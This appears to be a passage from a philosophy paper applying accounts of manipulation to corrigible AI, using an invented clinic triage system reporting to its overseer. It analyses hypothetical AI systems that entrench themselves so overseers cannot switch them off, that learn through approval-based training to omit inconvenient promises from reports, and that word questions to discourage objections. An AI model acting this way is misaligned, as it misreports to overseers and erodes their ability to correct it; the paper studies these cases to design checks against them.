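A similar problem arises when someone manipulates a person by changing her circumstances. In a 1978 example by Joel Rudinow, a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man called Smith, who then climbs a water tower and makes a scene until the police bring him back and ask the clinic to keep him. The admitting officer is not fooled and makes no mistake, but she no longer has any real alternative. In 1996 Noggle preferred to call this "maneuvering" and set it aside. That may be a reasonable use of words, but a rule for AI that left out such cases would have a serious gap. A system could get so many services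 to depend on it that any sensible overseer would leave it running. Designers who adopted the mistake account would need a separate rule against this, such as Soares and colleagues' requirement that a system preserve its programmers' ability to correct it. The indifference account arguably covers the case already, since the system's choice has nothing to do with showing its overseer reasons.

However, Klenk's account does not handle pressure as smoothly as he suggests. Mark's threat gives Carola a reason to eat, just as the threat in Klenk's robbery example gives the victim a reason to pay. If announcing a threat counts as revealing a reason, then neither Mark nor the robber is manipulating on Klenk's account. If only reasons that exist independently of the threat count, both are, and coercion becomes a kind of manipulation. Taylor's case has another problem, because Klenk never says who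 is trying to influence him. Taylor may simply have noticed what the house expects, and an account based on an influencer's aims applies only when somebody has chosen a means of influence.

The cafeteria case is better evidence for Klenk. The manager is improving the students' choices by his own standards, and he is probably right, so it is hard to identify a fault that he wants them to have, as the trickery account requires. He also seems not to count as a manipulator under Barnhill's clause about self-interest. Defenders of the trickery account can point out that the students end up responding to the position of the food, which is irrelevant to what they should eat. Klenk replies that this is a side effect. The manager wants them to eat salad, and a second manager who wanted them to choose for poor reasons would be no more or less manipulative. This is a good argument against requiring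 an intention to produce a fault, but not against a definition that only requires the influence to work through a fault, as the mistake account does in Noggle's encyclopedia article.

Some people deny that the manager manipulates anyone, because something has to be at eye level. The encyclopedia article challenges this argument with an example. Jones is riding a subway train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another, and he deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him. Likewise, the manager can't defend a deliberate arrangement merely by saying that some arrangement was inevitable, though the comparison doesn't show that the manager's arrangement is manipulation.

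Klenk expects defenders of the trickery account to add further norms to it, and he argues that this will fail. In one of his examples, a politician makes sexist remarks because his opponents' angry response will win him undecided voters. Their anger fits what he said. A defender could say that the opponents still broke a norm against acting on insincere influence, but Klenk objects that this is close to circular, because it defines manipulation as getting someone to break a norm against being manipulated. If the broken norm instead binds the politician, the account becomes a theory about the influencer.

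A simpler reply is that the opponents want to defeat this man, and he has led them to respond in a way that helps him. Choosing a means that undermines one's own goal is a mistake in the ordinary sense, so the mistake account can include the case without a new norm. It can't include the politician who wins votes with good arguments that she doesn't care about, because her voters have made no mistake. Deciding whether she manipulates them would therefore help decide between the two accounts.

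### A survey of what people perceive as manipulative

Most of this argument relies on philosophers' own judgements about cases. Dekker (2024) instead surveyed members of the Dutch public for *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis at TU Delft that Klenk co-supervised. Dekker invented a campaign that used a social norm to encourage people to use energy at other times. Dekker varied whether the campaign came from the government or an energy company, and whether its makers took care to give reasons. Respondents judged how manipulative it was, and how far it bypassed rationality, hid something, tricked people or showed indifference to giving reasons. Dekker received 152 responses and could use 100.

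Perceived indifference and the perception that the campaign bypassed rationality both predicted judgements of manipulation, but perceived trickery and covertness did not. The experiment supports Klenk much less than these results seem to. When the campaign gave no reasons, respondents saw its makers as more indifferent but did not see the campaign as more manipulative, so the study shows only a correlation between the two ratings. When Dekker asked respondents what manipulation means, their descriptions included trickery, hidden influence and bypassing reason, but nobody mentioned indifference. Dekker suggests that people may describe what manipulation consists of and overlook what it lacks.

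The finding that trickery predicted nothing is also weak evidence, because the study used a single example. The campaign was straightforward, and Dekker thinks respondents probably saw no attempt to create false beliefs. A survey about a swindler might have given the opposite result. After a pre-test, Dekker revised the material to spell out the effects of using social norms, but ratings of manipulation stayed low. The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. They were more educated than the general population, and 100 of them may be too few to reveal modest effects.

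A further doubt concerns the questions about indifference, which covered whether the campaign's makers showed interest in explaining reasons, made clear why people should act, and aimed to educate. Someone could answer these largely by noting whether the campaign contained reasons, which does not establish why its makers chose their method.

### Doing without a definition

Cohen doubts that any definition of this sort can succeed. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), he argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits every case, and that we recognise manipulation by its resemblance to clear examples. A metaphor unites these examples, that of "mechanification", or operating a person as one would a machine. The metaphor fits better the more an influencer intends to operate someone like this, gets inside her head, exploits her psychological weaknesses, hides what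 he is doing, produces effects she doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. Many of these features come in degrees, so Cohen sees a continuum between manipulation and other influence, with no sharp boundary.

An AI could use Cohen's features as warning signs. To do so, it would need to know a lot about the target, including what she wants and where she is vulnerable, but not what is good for her. Designers would still have to choose a threshold at which the system should stop, because a continuum doesn't provide one.

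Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, adds that no feature that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced a September 2026 issue in which Cohen and Noggle each present their view and respond to the other's, and a March 2027 issue with comments by four other authors.

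Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we can answer the important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. In her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right. For example, one might say that a swindler wrongs his victim by taking her savings, and that his trick adds no separate wrong. Gibert then has to find, in every clearly wrongful case, an infringed right that we have independent grounds to believe in. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Lawyers and poker players work under special rules, so their conduct may show only that the default has exceptions.

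Barnhill has made a more practical suggestion, which is to identify the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. An AI's designers could follow this advice and forbid indifference to reasons, whether or not that is what "manipulation" means. Counterexamples from ordinary usage would then matter less, and the rule would have to be judged by how well it protects overseers. Designers could instead list rights that the AI must not infringe, but a system with an incentive to mislead its overseers would look for influence that the list had missed, just as Soares and colleagues feared a system would look for ways around a penalty. A ban on indifference is harder to evade in this way, because a system searching for such a gap is already choosing its influence for some purpose other than revealing reasons.

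## How much an AI must know to reveal reasons

A ban on indifference requires an AI to choose its messages in order to reveal reasons. How much it must know about values to do this depends on what counts as a reason and on how it distinguishes reasons from other facts.

In an invented example, an AI system at a clinic sorts patients' messages by urgency, and its overseer has to decide whether to keep an update. The clinic has tested the old version and the update on the same 1,000 urgent messages, 100 of them from patients writing in a second language.

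| Urgent messages | Missed by the old version | Missed by the update |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from patients writing in their first language | 36 | 18 |
| 100 from patients writing in a second language | 5 | 9 |
| All 1,000 | 41 | 27 |

The update misses fewer messages in total but more from the smaller group. The overseer asks the system for a report.

### Three meanings of "reason"

The easiest meaning of "reason" for an AI to apply covers only what the target already accepts as a reason. If the overseer has always judged updates by the total number of missed messages, the fall from 41 to 27 is a reason for her to keep this one. The AI can learn this from her past decisions or by asking her, without judging whether she is right. But if she has never thought about patients' languages, the rise from 5 to 9 is not a reason for her, and the AI may leave it out.

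One of Klenk's cases shows the problem with counting every consideration a person accepts as a reason. Bart firmly believes that anyone associated with donkeys ought to hold office. Kelly wants him to vote for Joe Biden, whose party has a donkey as its symbol. There is ample evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart's views about whom to trust prevent him from taking it in, so Kelly appeals to his belief about donkeys. Klenk is unsure whether this is manipulation. Under this definition, Kelly has simply shown Bart a reason, and an AI could play on any prejudice its overseer held and sincerely claim that it was revealing reasons.

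In a second sense, a person's reasons follow from her aims and the facts, whether or not she has noticed them. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of a view like this in 1979, arguing that a person has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from what already moves her. Someone who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink what is in his glass if it is petrol, even though he thinks it is gin. Bart's donkeys presumably give him no reason to vote for anybody, since they have no bearing on what he wants from a government. But the overseer wants urgent cases treated in time, so the nine missed messages are a reason for her to hesitate, even if she would never have thought to ask about them.

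To apply this meaning, the AI must know the overseer's aims and what the update will do, and must predict how she would reason from one to the other. The prediction is manageable if sound deliberation only means correcting factual mistakes and noticing consequences. It is much harder if deliberation includes imagining other people's lives or reconsidering her aims, because her conclusions might then depend on where she started. Williams accepted that the boundary of sound deliberation is vague. The more reflection designers include, the closer they come to the idealised outcome that Armstrong thought an AI would have to know.

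The third meaning includes reasons that hold whatever the target thinks or wants. For example, the fact that the update serves second-language patients worse may count against it, even if the overseer would never care about this however long she deliberated. To identify such reasons, an AI would need to know what is truly worth caring about, and a value-light standard was meant to avoid requiring that knowledge. People also disagree about what is worth caring about. Some would say that every missed message is equally bad and only the total matters.

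An AI could partly avoid this difficulty by reporting moral opinions as facts about people. It can tell the overseer that many people would consider the change unfair, and explain why, without deciding whether they are right. To do this, it needs to know what people believe about fairness, and language models learn a lot about that from ordinary text. The AI would still have to decide whose opinions to mention.

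### Klenk's "internalist notion"

Klenk calls reason revealing "an internalist notion", meaning that the target must respond *because* she recognises the reason. This differs from Williams's view. A means of influence reveals reasons if it makes her more likely to do what reasons support, and to do it because she sees them. If the overseer keeps the update only because a rival clinic kept it, she may have made the right decision, but nobody has revealed a reason to her. Klenk's requirement is compatible with the view that some reasons hold regardless of what she wants, since people can come to recognise those too.

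To meet Klenk's requirement, the AI must know a good deal about the overseer's psychology, such as which terms she understands and how many figures she can take in at once. It can also check whether it has succeeded, for example by asking how many missed messages would make her reject the update. If she would approve it regardless of the number, the report has revealed nothing to her. The AI can do all this without a view about what is good for anyone. But the check can't distinguish reasons from other facts that move people. Bart would also pass it, because he would presumably vote differently if the party changed its symbol.

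In his 2021 preprint, Klenk calls reason revealing a "crucial but unclear" term and leaves its meaning open. Three years later, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, he still says that the ideal to which manipulators are indifferent needs a more detailed specification. This gap may be tolerable for a philosopher who wants to classify cases, since most examples involve influencers who plainly don't care about reasons of any kind. It is a bigger problem for designers, because filling it would require value judgements.

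### Aiming at reasons one has not identified

A detective can set out to catch whoever committed a murder without yet suspecting anyone in particular. Similarly, an AI might aim to reveal whatever reasons its overseer has without having worked out which facts those are. But it must judge that the nine missed messages count against the update before it can aim to show her that particular reason.

Klenk's original definition fits the broader aim. *(Online) Manipulation* defines the manipulator as someone who disregards whether a method reveals "eventually existing reasons", which seems to mean any reasons there may be. The definition names no particular reason, so an influencer could avoid manipulation without a list of what people ought to value. This is the best argument for the value-light claim. Scientists can aim at the truth before they know what it is, and someone who sincerely says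 something false is not lying. Likewise, an AI that sincerely tries to reveal reasons is not manipulative if it is wrong about which facts are reasons.

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, comes close to making this claim. He remarks that his account of manipulative behaviour reveals a lot about the manipulator and "next to nothing about the manipulatee", so he needs a second account, of what it is to *be* manipulated. That account relies heavily on values. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. For example, Iago wronged Othello by violating his entitlement to the truth, and Othello could complain about how he came to believe his wife was unfaithful even if she really had been. On this view, an AI would need a theory of injustice to judge whether somebody else had manipulated its overseer, but not to govern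 its own messages.

However, an aim does not determine what the AI should write. The clinic's system could accurately break down the missed messages by language, weekday, length or the first letter of the patient's surname. A report with every such breakdown would be so long that the overseer would learn less from it than from a single good page. If the system includes languages and leaves out surnames, it is acting on a view about which of them matters. It therefore has to adopt narrower aims to carry out the broad one.

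Definitions of honest persuasion often take for granted that the persuader knows which facts are relevant. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a study of how to measure manipulation by AI models, describes rational persuasion as providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, and trustworthy evidence". An AI can assess whether evidence is trustworthy by studying the world, but to assess whether a fact is relevant, it must also know what the fact should be relevant to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about nutrition labels, which give accurate information but may subtly lead shoppers to choose food for their health rather than for its taste. Whoever decided what to print on the label had some idea of what shoppers should consider.

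This objection shows that an AI must know something about values to reveal reasons, but not that it needs a complete theory of them, because one can often tell that a fact might matter to someone without knowing how much it should matter.

### Why disclosure requires less than advice

The clinic's figures make it possible to measure this difference. Suppose the overseer might give extra weight to patients writing in a second language, since the old version already served them slightly worse. Let *w* be the weight she would give, on reflection, to missing one of their messages, where missing anyone else's counts as 1. The update prevents 18 misses in the larger group and causes 4 more in the smaller one. By her own values, and if nothing else matters, she should keep it whenever

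$$18 > 4w, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < 4.5$$

The system has to know whether *w* is above or below 4.5 to advise her, but it only has to know that *w* could plausibly be either to decide that the breakdown by language belongs in the report. If it can't tell whether she would say 1 or 10, it can't recommend anything, but it has good reason to show her the figures. It can leave out a breakdown by surname because hardly anybody would give extra weight to patients whose names begin with M, so no plausible weight would make that breakdown decisive.

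On this approach, an AI that knows less about its overseer's values should advise less and disclose more. It still needs a rough idea of the range of things people care about, and it must have thought to consider languages. The approach is also too narrow if it considers only whether to keep or reject the update. Even an overseer with *w* = 1, who would keep the update, may want the breakdown so she can ask an engineer to fix the problem.

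The system can disclose uncertainty more easily than it can judge relevance. With only 100 messages from second-language patients, a rise from 5 misses to 9 could easily be due to chance. The system can work this out from the statistics alone. Turning the result into a verdict such as "no sign of a problem" requires a value judgment, because how sure the system should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. It can largely avoid that judgment by giving the sample size and a range of likely error rates.

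A system needs to know more about values to report consequences than to report statistics such as a sample size, but less than it would need to give advice. It may be able to estimate how long patients wait when it misses their messages, and how many of them end up in hospital. But every consequence has further consequences, for the clinic's insurance or the overseer's career, so the system has to decide which ones to report. It also has to decide how to describe them, since "serious harm" expresses a judgement that "a delay of two days" mostly leaves to the reader. It doesn't have to add the consequences up, as an adviser would.

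This advantage shrinks when the overseer has little time. If she will read only three lines, the system must rank the facts, which requires more than knowing that each might matter. Suppose it assigns a one-in-five chance to *w* being 10, and otherwise takes *w* to be 1. Without the breakdown, she will keep the update. If *w* is 10, that is a mistake equivalent to 4 × 10 − 18 = 22 ordinary missed messages, so the expected loss from leaving out the breakdown is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4 missed messages. The system can compare this number with the expected loss from leaving out something else, but the number comes directly from its guess about her values, and a different guess might put another fact first.

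Armstrong's valet, who had to choose which photographs went on top, was in this position. The overseer can make the system's task easier by doing more of the choosing herself, either by saying in advance which breakdowns she always wants or by asking follow-up questions. Neither method helps with a kind of reason that she has not thought of and the AI cannot recognise.

### How a feeling can reveal a reason

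A table of error rates doesn't convey what it is like to be one of the patients. Suppose one of the nine waited two days with appendicitis and later wrote a letter about it. If the system attaches the letter to its report, the overseer will learn few new facts but will probably feel more strongly about the ones she already knows.

This need not be manipulation on the indifference account. Klenk allows that an influencer can reveal reasons with a picture or a display of emotion as well as with an argument, since many of the ways people respond to reasons are affective. He contrasts his account with that of the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Klenk objects that we often have good reasons for thoughts and feelings we have not reflected on. For example,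 someone who screams because a child has run into the road reveals a good reason to brake, even though the driver has no time to deliberate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two milder examples. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even when smokers learn nothing new from them. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks people to imagine how an action would feel to the person it affects, and this too may work more through feeling than through facts. A smoker may know the statistics but not give them the weight she thinks they deserve, and a graphic picture may help her give them that weight.

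The encyclopedia points out that anyone who accepts some emotional appeals as rational must say which ones are manipulative. On the indifference account, the answer depends on why the influencer chose the appeal. The system was trying to reveal a reason if it attached the letter to help the overseer understand what a missed message can mean, but it was manipulating her if it attached the letter because upset people tend to reject updates.

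But a sincere system needs to know more about values to use the letter well than to use the table. A figure leaves the overseer to decide how much it matters, whereas a moving letter influences that decision through her feelings, so the system has to consider whether those feelings are in proportion. The letter conveys the harm done when the update misses a message, but not the harm that the update prevents. The system could add a letter from a patient whose message the old version missed and the update caught. But whether the two letters together give a fair impression depends partly on *w*, which the system doesn't know.

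Banning letters would not make the report neutral, since people often feel too little in response to numbers. A cautious designer might have the system provide letters only when the overseer asks, and draw them at random from all the patients whose messages either version missed. The overseer would still see individual cases, but the system would not choose which ones.

### The medication poster

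The AI may not need to care about the same things as its overseer, however much it needs to know about them. The marketer in Klenk's example, whose poster gives the real benefits of a new medicine, may want people to buy it purely because she will profit. But Klenk asks that her aim be for them to buy it because they see their own reasons to do so.

Klenk used the poster to argue against the view that manipulators are careless about whether a change is reasonable for the target. He also argues that someone who cares whether the outcome is good for people, but not how she brings it about, seems manipulative to him, while someone who cares how she influences people, but not whether the outcome is good for them, does not. The second judgment is open to doubt. A marketer who carefully explains a medicine to people she knows will never benefit from it is at least at fault in some other way, and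 if she doesn't tell them they won't benefit, she has not revealed the reason that matters most to them.

The argument matters for corrigibility because it shows that an AI can avoid manipulating its overseer without adopting her ends, approving of them or wanting her life to go well. This is useful to designers, because a system with its own plans for the overseer's good might pursue them against her instructions. The agent in Potham and Harms's example did so when it gave the food from the pantry to a food bank.

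Even a marketer who doesn't care about people's ends has to know what they are. She can fill a poster with a drug's benefits only because she knows that people want less pain and longer lives. This is easy when almost everyone shares those aims. It is harder if the drug adds a year of life but leaves people too drowsy to drive, because some would accept that tradeoff and others would not. A poster that states both effects lets people choose for themselves. To write it, the marketer has to know that people care about driving as well as living longer, but not which they should prefer.

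## Reasons the AI cannot recognize

A marketer who had never learned that people care about driving would leave the drowsiness off her poster and believe she had told them everything relevant. She would have missed one of their reasons without being indifferent to them. An AI could miss a whole class of reasons in the same way, which is probably the most serious objection to using the indifference account as a value-light standard.

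Suppose that last year the clinic's overseer wrote to a patients' association, promising to consult it before changing how the clinic sorts messages from second-language patients. She has since forgotten. The AI system has her letter on file and would quote it if anyone asked. But the system counts something as a reason only if it affects what happens to patients, so it doesn't count the promise itself as a reason. It writes a careful report, with all the error rates and the breakdown by language, and leaves the letter out. The overseer keeps the update and breaks her promise, though she would have waited if the report had reminded her of it.

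An AI that aims to reveal reasons to its overseer can show her only what it counts as a reason. If it does not recognize some kinds of reasons she has, it will always leave them out, and her decisions will drift away from what those reasons support. Yet its aim to reveal reasons fully explains each report, which is all the indifference account requires. The system also passes the counterfactual test, even the improved version, because it would not have sent the report if it had expected the report to reveal no reasons. So an AI can meet the standard and still steer its overseer. To prevent this, designers would apparently have to teach it everything that can be a reason for her, which a value-light standard was supposed to make unnecessary.

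One of Klenk's suggestions for detecting indifference has the same problem. He proposes comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced for that user if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. But someone has to write the report used for comparison. If the system writes it using its own idea of a reason, both reports will omit the promise, so they will match. If a person with a fuller idea of reasons writes it, the comparison will expose the omission, but it will also make every honest omission look like indifference.

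### A gap with no motive behind it

In the simplest case, the system overlooks promises by accident, because its developers trained it on medical records and outcome statistics, where promises seldom appear.

Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, distinguishes people who have never considered an issue from people who have considered it and are mistaken. The system's gap about promises is of the first kind, but a gap about loyalty could easily be of the second. Suppose the overseer hesitates because a colleague spent two years building the old version, and she feels she owes him a say. The system has learned about the sunk-cost fallacy, the error of continuing with something merely because one has already invested in it. It classifies her loyalty as an example of this fallacy and leaves the colleague out to help her think clearly. In doing so, it makes a judgement about how much loyalty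 matters.

Gaps like these do not favour the system's own proposals, because the system omits forgotten promises that would have counted for an update as well as those that would have counted against it. But if the overseer relies on its reports for years, the clinic will break more promises than she would have chosen to break, and she may not notice.

### A gap that training has rewarded

Now suppose that the developers try several versions of the system and keep whichever gets the most proposals approved. In an example with invented numbers, no promise is relevant in 80 percent of decisions, and the overseer approves 60 percent of the proposals. In another 10 percent of decisions, a promise counts against the proposal, and mentioning it cuts the approval rate to 30 percent. In the last 10 percent, a promise counts in favour of the proposal, and mentioning it raises the rate to 80 percent.

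| Version of the system | No relevant promise | Promise against | Promise in favour | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions every promise | 60% | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| Mentions no promises | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mentions only helpful promises | 60% | 60% | 80% | 62% |

The developers keep the version that mentions only helpful promises, although they never asked it to leave out the others. The system may judge each inconvenient promise too old or too informal to be binding, and then sincerely report all the remaining reasons, without any plan to hide anything.

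Klenk describes something similar in web design. Some tools show visitors several versions of a page and automatically adopt whichever performs best. The site's owner may want only more sales and know nothing about the tricks on the winning page. Klenk thinks the owner may still be acting manipulatively, because he is indifferent to how the page influences people. The clinic's system is a harder case, since it does aim to reveal reasons. Whether it manipulates depends on how far back the explanation of its choices goes. Its present aim explains why it included everything it counts as a reason, but its training, which selected for approval, explains why it does not count inconvenient promises. Klenk's functional reading permits the longer explanation, because it explains a choice of means by what that choice was selected to achieve.

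The system may also retain some ability to recognise such reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes Susan, whose friends tell her that she has no duty to pay taxes. Their arguments don't convince her, but she badly wants to fit in, so she talks herself into not paying, while still believing unconsciously that this is wrong. Some philosophers hold that she is to blame because she acted against that belief, even though it was unconscious. Similarly, the clinic's system might dismiss an inconvenient promise in its report, yet answer correctly when a researcher asks, in an unrelated conversation, whether such a promise is binding. Training would then have left the system able to recognise the reason, and only stopped it from using that ability where doing so would lead to fewer approvals.

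### Whether an adviser must share a person's faith

An AI can also go wrong by mentioning a consideration that the overseer treats as a reason but the AI does not. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed a condition that seems to forbid this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes ideal persuasion in a democracy instead of defining manipulation directly. In his ideal, persuaders never appeal to reasons they do not accept or to emotions they do not share. In *Power and persuasion* (2015), he grants that perhaps no actual persuasion fully meets his conditions, and offers them as a standard for judging how manipulative an exchange is.

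The condition has two advantages. It identifies manipulation in Kelly's appeal to Bart's belief about donkeys, which Kelly presumably did not share, and in the case of Gorin's sceptical candidate. Applying it also requires little knowledge of values, because an AI only has to compare its message with its own standards.

Taken literally, though, Dowding's condition would make an AI a bad adviser. Suppose the supplier can install the update only on a Saturday, with the overseer present, and the overseer is an observant Jew who does not work on the Sabbath. She is concentrating on the error rates and has not noticed the date. The AI does not regard religious law as a reason for anything. Dowding's condition would let it print the date somewhere in the report, but not present the date to her as a reason to hesitate. A rule against manipulation would then require the AI to play down the fact she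 would most want to know.

An adviser can mention the demands of a person's faith without sharing it. An accountant with no religion can warn a client that a loan conflicts with her religious duties. The accountant does not share the client's commitment but accepts that it gives her a reason to refuse the loan. Dowding and a co-author later relaxed the condition in this direction by allowing people who act on someone else's behalf to give advice in terms of that person's outlook. For example, a financial adviser may think that fossil fuels are the most lucrative investment and still not suggest them to a client who worries about the environment.

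This exception is riskier when the adviser wants a particular answer. Jewish law allows people to break the Sabbath to save a life. A system that is trying to keep its update might point out that missed urgent messages can kill, and conclude that her faith permits the Saturday installation. The doctrine may well be relevant, but the overseer or her rabbi should decide whether it covers sorting software that could wait until Monday. If the system brings up the exception because doing so will win approval, it is using her faith to get what it wants, as the sceptical candidate did.

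Designers could allow an AI to cite reasons that it does not accept, as long as it follows two rules. It must make clear whose reason it is, for instance by writing "you have said that you keep the Sabbath", and it must mention such reasons whichever option they favour. A system that raises a user's religion only when this helps its proposal breaks the second rule, as does one that mentions promises only when they help. To follow both rules, an AI needs to know in detail what the user's religion requires, including points on which its authorities disagree. As with moral opinions, it can learn all this as fact about what people believe.

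### The reply that the omission is only a mistake

Defenders of the indifference account can answer that a sincere omission is incompetence rather than manipulation. Most philosophers who write about blame would agree that this kind of ignorance is an excuse. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on responsibility, John presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John does not seem to be to blame unless he is at fault for not knowing what the button did.

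Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy extend the excuse to people who know the facts but do not realise they are acting wrongly. If they are right, and if AI systems can have excuses at all, the system that knows about the promise but does not see that it matters has an excuse too. Good motives may strengthen its case. Goodrich discusses Anne, who fails to save an infant but whose "unwitting wrongful action arose out of good motives". If people are to blame only for wrongs that come from bad desires, Anne would have to be excused.

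This reply is correct about the meaning of "manipulation", at least where the gap is innocent, and it requires no knowledge of values. But it only clears the AI of blame. The clinic has broken its promise whether or not its system was sincere, just as Mary's arm is broken whether or not John is at fault.

The distinction has some practical use, because a mistake is easier to correct than a bad aim. Once the overseer discovers the letter and tells a sincere system to report promises, it will report them, whereas a system that works for approval would look for something else to leave out. But the distinction helps her only after she has discovered the omission.

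### A duty to look for reasons

A more demanding reply is that caring about reasons includes looking for them. Klenk writes in his preprint that manipulators violate a norm of "care", and that some people manipulate unintentionally because they do not try hard enough to persuade. Someone who says she wants to find her keys but never looks for them does not want to find them very much. If the clinic's system never checks whether the overseer has commitments that bear on the update, one can reasonably doubt that it aims to reveal her reasons.

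A duty to inquire is hard to define. Wieland notes that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, while a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to help. A more promising idea is to derive the duty from other duties. A corrigible system has a duty to preserve its overseer's ability to correct it, so it should look hardest for facts that might lead her to reject its proposals. It can follow this guidance without being told what is good for her.

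It is also hard to say when someone who fails to look is to blame. Holly Smith (1983) uses the term "benighting act" for the earlier failure that leaves a person ignorant. John, for example, might have thrown away his employer's instruction booklet unread. Smith describes three traditional views, on which culpable ignorance is no excuse, a partial excuse or a full excuse for the harm that follows.

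Before choosing between them, we have to show that John was to blame for throwing away the booklet. If blame requires awareness, he must have known that he ought to read it or be to blame for not knowing, and the same question then arises about that ignorance. Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy conclude that this regress can end only in something a person did while fully aware that it was wrong. People seldom do this, so most ignorant wrongdoers would escape blame, and so would an AI that had never knowingly refused to look.

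William FitzPatrick thinks this is far too lenient. His example is Mr Potter, a businessman who thinks his ruthless methods are "permissibly aggressive". FitzPatrick holds that Potter is to blame if he could reasonably have learned better but didn't because of vices such as arrogance or dismissiveness. Levy replies that it isn't reasonable to expect Potter to learn better, since he sincerely regards every challenge to his methods as irrelevant.

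Levy's point is about blame, but it also explains why a duty to look may not protect the overseer. A system that does not count promises as reasons has no reason, by its own standards, to look for them. If it searches longer, it will find more facts about patients' outcomes, and it may read the letter several times and discard it each time.

For designers, the more useful question is whether the system could have recognised the reason. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy rejects tracing blame back to an earlier knowing choice because this takes too narrow a view of what people control, and bases his own account on people's capacities. A system that explains well in other conversations why promises matter has the capacity to recognise such reasons, and a duty to look for them gives it a reason to use that capacity when it writes reports. The duty does not help if the system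 lacks the capacity altogether.

Doubt is an intermediate case. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who are unsure whether an act is wrong can be to blame for going ahead, since they morally ought to hold back when their actions might do harm. By the same reasoning, a system that assigns even a small chance to the promise mattering should mention it, because adding a line to a report takes little effort. A duty to look therefore gives the overseer some protection, but it works only if the system roughly knows what kinds of things people treat as reasons, and it fails for any kind that the system is certain does not count.

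### Asking the overseer and admitting limits

The AI does not have to find every reason by itself. Before it sends the report, it can ask the overseer what else matters to her and tell her which kinds of reasons it handles badly.

Asking requires less knowledge of values than a duty to look, but the wording of the question matters. "Is there anything else?" will probably get a quick "no" from a busy person. "Have you promised anyone a say in this?" is much more likely to remind her of the patients' association. Whoever writes the better question must already know that people make promises and regard them as binding. The designers could supply that knowledge in a checklist covering promises, religious duties, obligations to colleagues and legal requirements.

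A checklist works because a system can recognise a promise without recognising that it matters. A system that gives promises no weight may still find them in the clinic's correspondence as reliably as it finds dates. Designers can tell it to list every promise that mentions the subject of the decision and leave the overseer to judge their importance. They can treat loyalty the same way. If the overseer says that she owes her colleague a say, the system can record this in her own words without deciding whether it is an obligation or a sunk cost.

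Of the four replies, this one gives the overseer the most protection against an innocent gap, because it doesn't rely on the AI's judgement about what counts. But the overseer has forgotten her promise, so an open question may not remind her of it, and the checklist includes only the kinds of reasons its authors thought of. An admission of limits is useful if it is specific, such as "this report does not consider promises", but neither the AI nor its designers can write one about a gap they haven't discovered. A general warning that the report may be incomplete is always true, and people soon stop reading it.

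A system trained on approvals could also learn to ask questions that discourage objections while appearing to invite them, such as "Is there any reason to make patients wait for a safer system?" To prevent this, people rather than the system should write the questions, and the system should ask them every time, even when it expects the answer to hurt its proposal.

### Wilful and reckless blindness

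The last reply is that some ignorance is itself a form of indifference. Marcia Baron allowed for something like this when she included recklessness in her description of the manipulator, and criminal law has a more detailed version. If a driver suspects that someone has hidden drugs in his car and deliberately avoids looking, courts commonly treat him as though he knew he was smuggling. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019), by the legal scholar Alexander Sarch, gives the traditional justification that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge.

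Sarch thinks that many courts apply this idea too broadly, and he limits it with a duty to investigate. His claim, quoted in Webster (2021), compares two people who commit the same crime and differ only in that one knows the incriminating fact and the other is wilfully ignorant of it. The ignorant one is at least as culpable if his ignorance involves a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to inform himself reasonably. *Review of Criminally Ignorant* argues that some limit is necessary because wilful ignorance seems less culpable when a person has a justification or excuse for it. The clinic might have such a justification for barring its system from reading the overseer's private letters. The system would then miss any promises she made in them, and nobody should count this against the system.

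The developers of the system trained on approvals are more like the driver than the system is, because the system may never have suspected that it was missing anything. The developers were wilfully blind if they suspected that rewarding approvals would teach the system to overlook objections and decided not to check, and reckless if they knew of the risk and did not bother to. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* argues that the courts' own reasoning commits them to treating some reckless ignorance like knowledge too, whenever it is equally culpable. A designer who adopted the same principle would say that the developers influenced the overseer manipulatively, even though the system itself was sincere.

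Blaming the developers does not by itself help her, but the idea suggests a check that would. Testers can give the system pairs of invented decisions that differ only in whether a promise counts for or against its proposal. If the gap is innocent, the system will leave out the promise in both cases. If the system mentions the promise only when it helps the proposal, the gap serves the system's goal, and on the functional reading its reports are manipulative even though it sincerely tries to reveal whatever it counts as a reason. Developers who find this pattern before release can retrain the system or stop rewarding approvals.

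Testers can run the check without taking a view on how much promises matter, and the AI needs no new knowledge of values. But the testers must think of promises before they can test for them. They also need other checks for innocent gaps, because a system that overlooks every promise, helpful or not, passes this one.

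## Harmless influence the account condemns and selective persuasion it permits

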